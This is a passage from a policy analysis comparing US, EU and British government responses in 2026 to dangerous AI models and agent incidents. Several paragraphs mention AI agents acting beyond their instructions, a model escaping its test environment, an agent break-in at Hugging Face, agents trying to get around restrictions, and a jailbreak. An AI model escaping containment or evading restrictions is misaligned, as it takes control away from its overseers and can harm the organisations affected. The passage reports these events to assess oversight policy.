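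The accord does little to ensure that companies act on what auditors find. An auditor who found that a model regularly escaped its test environment would report to a committee of the company's own board. The accord sets no penalties or deadlines and gives officials no power to step in. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police". The outside audits are still an improvement on purely internal checks, provided that the auditors can afford to lose a client. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

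Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a move in the opposite direction from June, when the government wanted to examine models itself. The accord does not end the June review, so the two can coexist. But the agent incidents, in which no person intended an attack, led the administration to rely more on the companies where they occurred.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group is to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. California already requires some of these reports. Lori Trahan, the lead sponsor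 of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the group lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

### The EU in July and Britain in October

The European Commission published its plan on AI and cybersecurity on 7 July 2026. The plan's summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the general danger that attackers will use AI to automate their work, but no particular incident. The timing and contents suggest that officials had Mythos in mind. Under one measure, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency will develop a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cyber defence. Europeans had reason to want one, because a week and a half earlier the American government had restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

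The Commission will also improve its ability to evaluate models before they go on sale in the EU, and set up a secure platform on which hospitals, banks and energy companies can test AI tools. The summary omits loss of control, but this matters less than it would in the United States because the AI Act and its code of practice already cover the risk. A better evaluation team would make the Act's penalties more credible, since the Commission cannot fine a developer for dangers it fails to detect.

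Britain's new measures go further on AI agents. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government must prepare for serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, does not name the incident that prompted this. The break-in at Hugging Face is the most likely cause, because it became public in July and Narayan told the House in September that agents could increasingly act on their own.

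The statement promises a specialist capability to respond to major incidents, but officials from the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and a government department are still "developing our plans" for what to do when agents cause serious harm. The government would have to find out what had gone wrong, contain it and help those affected. The statement does not say who would be in charge, or whether that person could order a company to disconnect its agents.

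The government is also considering changing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as health care, energy and drinking water, so that it deals with loss of control as well as cyberattacks. One idea is to have organisations report near misses. This would be valuable because an agent that tries and fails to get around a restriction causes no harm, so the operator has no reason to tell anyone. A dozen such reports from different companies could reveal a fault in a model they all use.

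Britain had already begun other measures. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 security flaws in 18 departments' software, and the government extended the work. The AI Security Institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said officials had spent weeks in talks with the companies and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. That access is not secure, because it depends on such talks and Britain still has no law it could use if they failed.

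### The six questions applied to the new measures

| Measure (2026) | Risk named? | Action? | Agency? | Deadline? | Money? | Consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Order 14409 (June) | Yes: AI-enabled cyberattacks | Voluntary review, clearinghouse, stronger federal defences | NSA, Treasury, Homeland Security and others | 30 or 60 days | No new money | None for developers |
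| US, export controls (June) | Partly: a jailbreak | Restrict access to two models | Commerce | No | Not needed | Yes: both models went offline |
| EU, plan on cybersecurity and AI (July) | Yes: automated cyberattacks | Evaluate models, test platform, access blueprint | Commission, EU cybersecurity agency | None in the summary | None in the summary | Left to existing EU laws |
| US, GOLD EAGLE (July) | Yes: software flaws | Find, rank and fix flaws | Treasury, with others | 30 days, for forming it | Existing budgets | No |
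| US, review framework (August) | Yes: cyber abilities | Government access before release | NSA, for the threshold | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished, but taking part is voluntary |
| US, industry accord (September) | Yes: cyber, biological and chemical dangers, unintended access | Controls, audits, board oversight | None; the companies themselves | No | No | No |
| Britain, measures announced in October | Yes: cyberattacks, loss of control | Incident plans, model tests, stronger government defences | Cyber security centre, AI Security Institute | No | No amount | No |

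The June order sets deadlines, which the Action Plan lacked, and agencies appear to have met most of those that the public can check. Only the export controls forced a developer to do anything, and no published test supported them.

### Failure of foresight or useful preparation

The record partly supports both critics and defenders of the plans. A critic could say that 2026 showed the plans were inadequate, because governments had written them around growth and officials had to improvise when a dangerous model appeared. A defender could reply that no plan predicts every event, and that governments responded within weeks because they already had people who could test models and talk to the companies.

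The criticism of poor foresight is weak for cyberattacks, because the Action Plan had assigned CAISI to test for them nine months before Mythos Preview. The plan did not set out what should follow a bad result, which was the issue in the dispute over Anthropic's models. The criticism is much stronger for loss of control. Even Britain, which had an institute studying the risk, began to plan its response to such an incident only after one had happened elsewhere.

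Preparation clearly helped in Britain, where the AI Security Institute had more than 100 specialists and could test new models immediately. That preparation came mostly from the Bletchley period of 2023, and the 2025 plan only continued it. In the United States, the response relied mainly on the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and export law, all of which predate the Action Plan. The plan probably helped preserve CAISI. But Transformer reported that CAISI's tests had little influence on the export controls. If so, the tests are poor evidence that the plan made the response possible.

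The June order came about two months after Mythos Preview, and the accord came about two months after news of the Hugging Face break-in, but the two responses differed in strength. Trump gave agencies tasks and deadlines for dealing with cyberattacks, which the plan had named, but accepted a promise on agents acting on their own, which it had not named. The difference may be because plans build capacity, or because governments simply find hackers a more familiar problem.

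Several kinds of records would help distinguish between these explanations. One is any record of how the classified tests were developed. The plan deserves some of the credit if the NSA adapted tests that CAISI had developed after July 2025, but very little if the agency wrote them from scratch within 60 days. CAISI's staff numbers and budget before and after the plan would show whether it gained anything beyond being mentioned in the plan. Emails from June could show whether anyone consulted the test results before deciding to restrict Fable 5.

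A comparison with countries that have neither a plan nor a testing institute would also help, but few of them host a frontier developer, so most have not faced the same decisions. The next dangerous model may be more informative, because it will show whether the work of 2026 produced a lasting procedure that officials follow and the developer knows beforehand. If the company again learns the standard only during negotiations, the government will have gained experience but will still have no plan for a failed test.
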